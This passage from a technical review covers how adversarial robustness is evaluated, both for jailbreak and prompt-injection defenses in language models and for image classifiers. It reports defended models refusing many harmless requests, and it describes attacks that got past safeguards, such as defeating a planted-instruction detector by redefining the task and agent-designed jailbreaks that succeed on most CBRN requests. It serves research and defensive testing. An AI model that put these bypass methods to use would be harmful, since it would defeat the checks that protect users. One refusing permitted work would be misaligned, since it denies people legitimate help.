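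Text attacks such as PAIR measure robustness imprecisely, so a low success rate from one of them is weak evidence that a model is robust. Three groups tested R2D2 with PAIR and got attack success rates of 7.5%, 48% and 60%. PAIR's result depends on the model that writes the prompts and on the judge, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers alone could change a measured success rate by up to 30%.

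Human testers found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers conversed with defended versions of Llama 3 for up to 30 minutes per attempt. Three of the defenses were openly available, and of these only LAT was based on adversarial training. Against each of the three, the testers' success rate on the 240 requests was at least 19.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Most successful human attempts took more than one turn, while the automated attacks used only one. Sheshadri and colleagues had also found prompts by hand that got past their own model, though with some difficulty.

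### Defenses trained on fixed or weak attacks

The broadest re-evaluation so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of the twelve. R2D2, CAT and LAT were not among the twelve, most of which were special prompts, filters or detectors.

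Three of the defenses trained on adversarial examples, but without a strong attack that kept adapting to the model. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a document or web page. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, and the success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. These failures are closer to the image cases than R2D2's is, because the later attacks had the same goal as the training examples and only searched harder, though none of the three defenses used min–max training. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses to image networks trained on weak perturbations. In their view, only attacks optimized during training have given meaningful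 robustness, and only to the space of attacks that optimization covered.

An experiment in *MixAT* supports the first part of that view. MixAT rephrases harmful requests and then adds CAT's embedding changes. When the researchers generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, instead of on the model as it trained, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3.

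Another of the twelve defenses, Data Sentinel, used a min–max objective to fine-tune a model that detects planted instructions. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the detector missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed the detector in every case by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it. As with R2D2, optimizing attacks during training did not protect the model against a type of attack that the search had not covered.

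### Partial robustness and refusals of harmless requests

*MixAT* also compares several of these models on the same 40 HarmBench requests. The any-attack column counts a request as a failure for the model if at least one of seven tests succeeds, one of which is simply asking. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. XSTest is designed to reveal excessive refusal.

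| Model | GCG | Persuasive rephrasing | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, undefended | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, Zephyr 7B | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT, Zephyr 7B | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 47.5% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT, Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
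| LAT, Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| MixAT, Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

Every defended model is more robust than its undefended counterpart, so none has collapsed the way image networks trained with FGSM did. CAT's protection on Llama 3 is very uneven, though. It cut GCG's success rate by 40 points, but PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests. LAT's result depends on details of training. When *MixAT* retrained it on Llama 3 with the public code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests instead of 40%.

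MixAT has the lowest overall rates, but its training includes persuasive rephrasing, and its developers ran these tests themselves. The 15% for Zephyr is six requests out of 40, and the tests used existing attacks rather than ones designed against MixAT. MixAT remained weakest against GCG, which was not part of its training. Adding some GCG examples reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%, but raised the estimated cost of training from about $8 to $64.

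The refusals matter because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Most of these methods include a loss on harmless conversations to avoid this degenerate solution. R2D2 still came fairly close to refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it answered only 42.5% of 40 plainly harmless requests written in the same commanding style as the harmful ones. It refused to tell a story when told to, but complied when asked politely.

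This problem mostly didn't show up in standard benchmarks, which often leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. R2D2 seldom refused without the template. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the undefended Zephyr refused none. Refusal rates also depend on which harmless requests are tested. CAT's Zephyr model answered 97.5% of the 40 simple requests when *MixAT* retested it, but only about half of those in XSTest.

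Some attacks still succeed against newer methods. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that its method lowered the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack on Mistral 7B from 94.3% to 26.4%. On Gemma 7B, the PAIR attack's success rate fell only from 68.6% to 40.3%. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which modifies CAT, CAPO and MixAT to give more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. WARDEN lowered attack success in most settings across four models, and helped most where the original method was most vulnerable, but it sometimes increased refusals of harmless requests. GAIRAT's similar weighting failed on images, so WARDEN needs testing against attacks designed for it.

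## Tests that reveal false robustness

Designing an attack for a particular defense takes time and skill, but on image classifiers, developers could have found signs of many of the false results with ready-made attacks. When attacks work properly, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack, a larger budget never raises accuracy, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change accuracy. If measurements break one of these rules, at least one attack has missed adversarial examples.

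### Checks with ready-made attacks

| Symptom | What it suggests | A case it would have caught | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is far lower under PGD than under FGSM | The network resists only single-step attacks | Plain FGSM training | PGD can get stuck too |
| A transfer attack is stronger than the white-box attack | The network's own gradients mislead the attack | Single-step training on ImageNet | An unsuitable source network can hide the problem |
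| A gradient-free attack is stronger than the gradient-based ones | The loss surface is too jagged or too flat for gradients to help | k-winners-take-all | Random components weaken gradient-free attacks as well |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The first attack stopped too early or got stuck | Logit squeezing | An attack can settle on a poor solution |
| Scaling the logits lowers accuracy | The cross-entropy gradient vanishes or favors the wrong classes | GAIRAT | The right factor may be above or below 1, and some losses ignore scale |
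| Aiming at each wrong class in turn lowers accuracy sharply | The untargeted attack pursues a class it cannot reach | Feature scattering | The attack is slow when there are many classes |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a very large budget | The attack is not working | Cross-entropy attacks on Atzmon and colleagues' network | An attack can pass and still fail at the normal budget |

Some of these signs also appear faintly in networks with real robustness, so their size matters. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases. Switching to it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for the 2017 PGD-trained network but by far more for feature scattering. On MNIST, the targeted version was usually slightly weaker. On ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong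 classes.

The large-budget check works because an attacker who may change each pixel by half of its full range can turn every image into the same flat gray, which the network can classify correctly for only one class. With the full range, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must reach zero. If a zero gradient stalls the attack, accuracy stays above zero and the check fails. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a passing result. Its networks train with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which could cause masking, but accuracy fell smoothly to 0% as the budget grew.

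However, passing such a test is only weak evidence of robustness. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size worked well against "Ensemble everything everywhere", but AutoAttack still failed to expose the defense's weakness at the standard limit.

### RobustBench's entry rules and warning

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, restricted their leaderboard to networks that a fixed set of attacks can test reliably. An entry has to meet three conditions:

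- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero, which excludes defenses that round pixel values.
- It always gives the same output for the same image, which excludes ME-Net and mixup inference.
- It does not run an optimization loop while classifying, which excludes defenses that adjust each image or internal state at test time.

The organizers argue that defenses outside these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also promise to relax a rule if someone develops a reliable standard test for the defenses it excludes.

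To have a network listed, developers must have a publicly available paper and share the network's weights with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers can list a network temporarily without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later. They also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, partly to stop developers from tailoring defenses to AutoAttack.

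AutoAttack runs the gradient-free Square Attack last, on images that have survived the gradient-based attacks. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than another 0.2 points (20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images), the software warns that the evaluation may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues added the warning after Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network by more than 10 points. That network was the only entry with a warning when they published the paper.

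The low threshold is useful because a gradient-free attack may find only a small part of a weakness. In the random ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built to demonstrate gradient masking, Square Attack lowered accuracy by about 2 points, but that would have been enough to trigger the warning. A warning does not prove that a network's robustness is false. Square Attack reduced the PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best single gradient-based attack, yet most of that network's robustness is real.

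### Mask-AT: false robustness by design

In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately designed a training method, Mask-AT, that misleads PGD. It adds a random change of up to six times ε to each pixel, takes one FGSM step, and clips the total change back to ε. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 100 starts anywhere between 52 and 148 and finishes between 92 and 108. If the FGSM step is also 8, the random change alone determines the final value of every pixel it moves by more than 16, which is two thirds of them.

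The method also smooths the labels heavily. On CIFAR-10, the true class receives 25% of the label and each of the nine wrong classes receives 8.3%.

An 18-layer network trained on ordinary labels, using single-step FGSM from a large random start, had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Training the network on smoothed labels instead raised its accuracy to about 75%. The gradient masking largely disappeared when Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one. The false robustness therefore came from combining weak training examples with smoothed labels, not from label smoothing alone.

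They then trained wider networks with Mask-AT and attacked them at 8/255.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| SVHN | 96.5% | 52.6% | 46.6% | 34.4% |

Several standard checks would have missed the problem on CIFAR-10. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 75.1% to 72.9%, so the attack seemed to have converged. Ordinary transfer attacks were also weak. Comparing losses gave a better clue, because accuracy was 8 points lower under the margin loss than under cross-entropy, while the gap for a PGD-trained network was 1 point. On SVHN, extra steps alone would have raised suspicion, because they lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 52.6%.

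The guided attack exposed the weakness by using a second network whose gradients are not masked. At each step, it passes the altered image through both the target network and the second network. One part of its objective pushes the target's logits away from those for the original image and towards the second network's logits for the altered image. The other part rescales the target's logits, multiplies them by the second network's, and computes cross-entropy on the result. Unlike an ordinary transfer attack, it uses the target's own gradients, so the perturbation is tailored to the target.

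Even the accuracies measured with the guided attack may be too high. That attack left the feature-scattering network with 40.9% accuracy, about 4 points more than AutoAttack did.

### Planting adversarial examples

The ready-made checks look for signs that an attack has failed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more direct test, which modifies the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then checks whether the attack finds it.

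For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 999 randomly altered copies within the budget, plus one copy in which every pixel changes by the full ε. That last copy is the planted adversarial example.
2. Keep all of the network's layers except the last, which normally produces the logits.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the 999 copies in one class and the planted example in another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
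4. Run the developers' original attack on the modified network.

The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, whether the planted one or another. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. Most of the network stays the same, so anything in the unchanged layers that masks gradients can still obstruct the attack.

The test also has to be hard enough that randomly chosen changes don't often succeed, because otherwise a weak attack will pass too. But if the planted example is too hard to find, a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random guessing.

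They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, including k-winners-take-all, mixup inference and adversarial interpolation. The other two had not yet been broken, and the low scores led to errors in their evaluations:

- The attack on a 2021 training method by Sarkar and colleagues found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had allowed some of the network's internal statistics to change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the attack from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 100% and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
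- A detector by Yang and colleagues had faced an attack that ignored the detector. The attack scored 26% when it had to find a planted example that the detector would accept. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the class the network predicted, when it should have moved them away from the true class, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other evaluation, of feature scattering, the test was too easy because random changes succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even with ten times as many altered copies.

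Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the original evaluation of a newer defense, "Ensemble everything everywhere", and the evaluation scored only 60%. That score alone would have shown that the reported accuracy was unreliable, before anyone developed a stronger attack.

### Should a fixed set of attacks be the standard?

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate defenses poorly. They blamed this partly on having to tune attacks separately for each defense. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

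Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their informal "no-free-lunch" argument is that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defenses they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues advise developers to focus on adaptive attacks and move results from standard attacks to an appendix.

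The two positions are compatible if developers treat AutoAttack as a minimum, but some treat it as sufficient. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that its results are unlikely to be inflated because AutoAttack combines several kinds of attack, including the gradient-free Square Attack. But Square Attack is a limited safeguard, since it left feature scattering with 59.12% accuracy when used alone. Others shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of the four attacks, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images, which gives accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's.

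For ordinary adversarially trained networks, recent evidence supports using AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack with a different design that yields the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack also remains much more reliable than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with a single-step method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

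The large gaps appear with unusual defenses such as "Ensemble everything everywhere", which RobustBench's rule against randomness would have excluded. Fixed attacks are even less reliable for language models, where they almost completely missed MetaSecAlign's weakness. It is therefore sensible to use AutoAttack to compare networks that meet RobustBench's conditions and to require an adaptive attack for anything else.

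Software can also check for some of the warning signs automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that one of its checks detected 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 100%, and new kinds of masking may be harder to detect.

### Can AI systems write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues' objection applies most clearly to a fixed tool. An AI agent could instead read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. This is plausible because recent breaks have mostly used known techniques. Zhang and colleagues, for example, broke "Ensemble everything everywhere" using only known techniques.

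*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break defenses. Each agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter without exceeding the allowed change. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark contains 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 simplified versions from a teaching course.

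In the first version of the study, the best agent on research code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its progress through the four stages of an attack shows where it had trouble.

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a usable form | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful multi-step attack | 11 |

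Many failures came from old or complicated software. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. But the agent also never found the right fix when a defense's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, and finding that fix is the main skill an adaptive attack requires.

Results improved within months. In the version Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defenses in research code. Several agents together broke 37% of those defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. A perfect score may be impossible, because some defenses could be truly robust. The 2017 PGD-trained network, for example, would count as unbroken under AutoAttack, because its accuracy under that attack is just over half its accuracy on unaltered images.

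Agents have also invented better attack algorithms for language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 existing attacks and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly proposed, wrote and tested improvements without human help. Their attacks outperformed the existing ones on random target outputs not used during development, even after the existing attacks' settings were automatically tuned.

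In *Claudini*, the best new agent-designed attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. *Claudini* also used agent-designed attacks against MetaSecAlign, so agents can already help test models trained to resist attacks.

These comparisons are with other automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts still routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models, although simple algorithms had long outperformed people at finding adversarial images. The agents also depended heavily on earlier human research and did significantly worse without the library of existing attacks.
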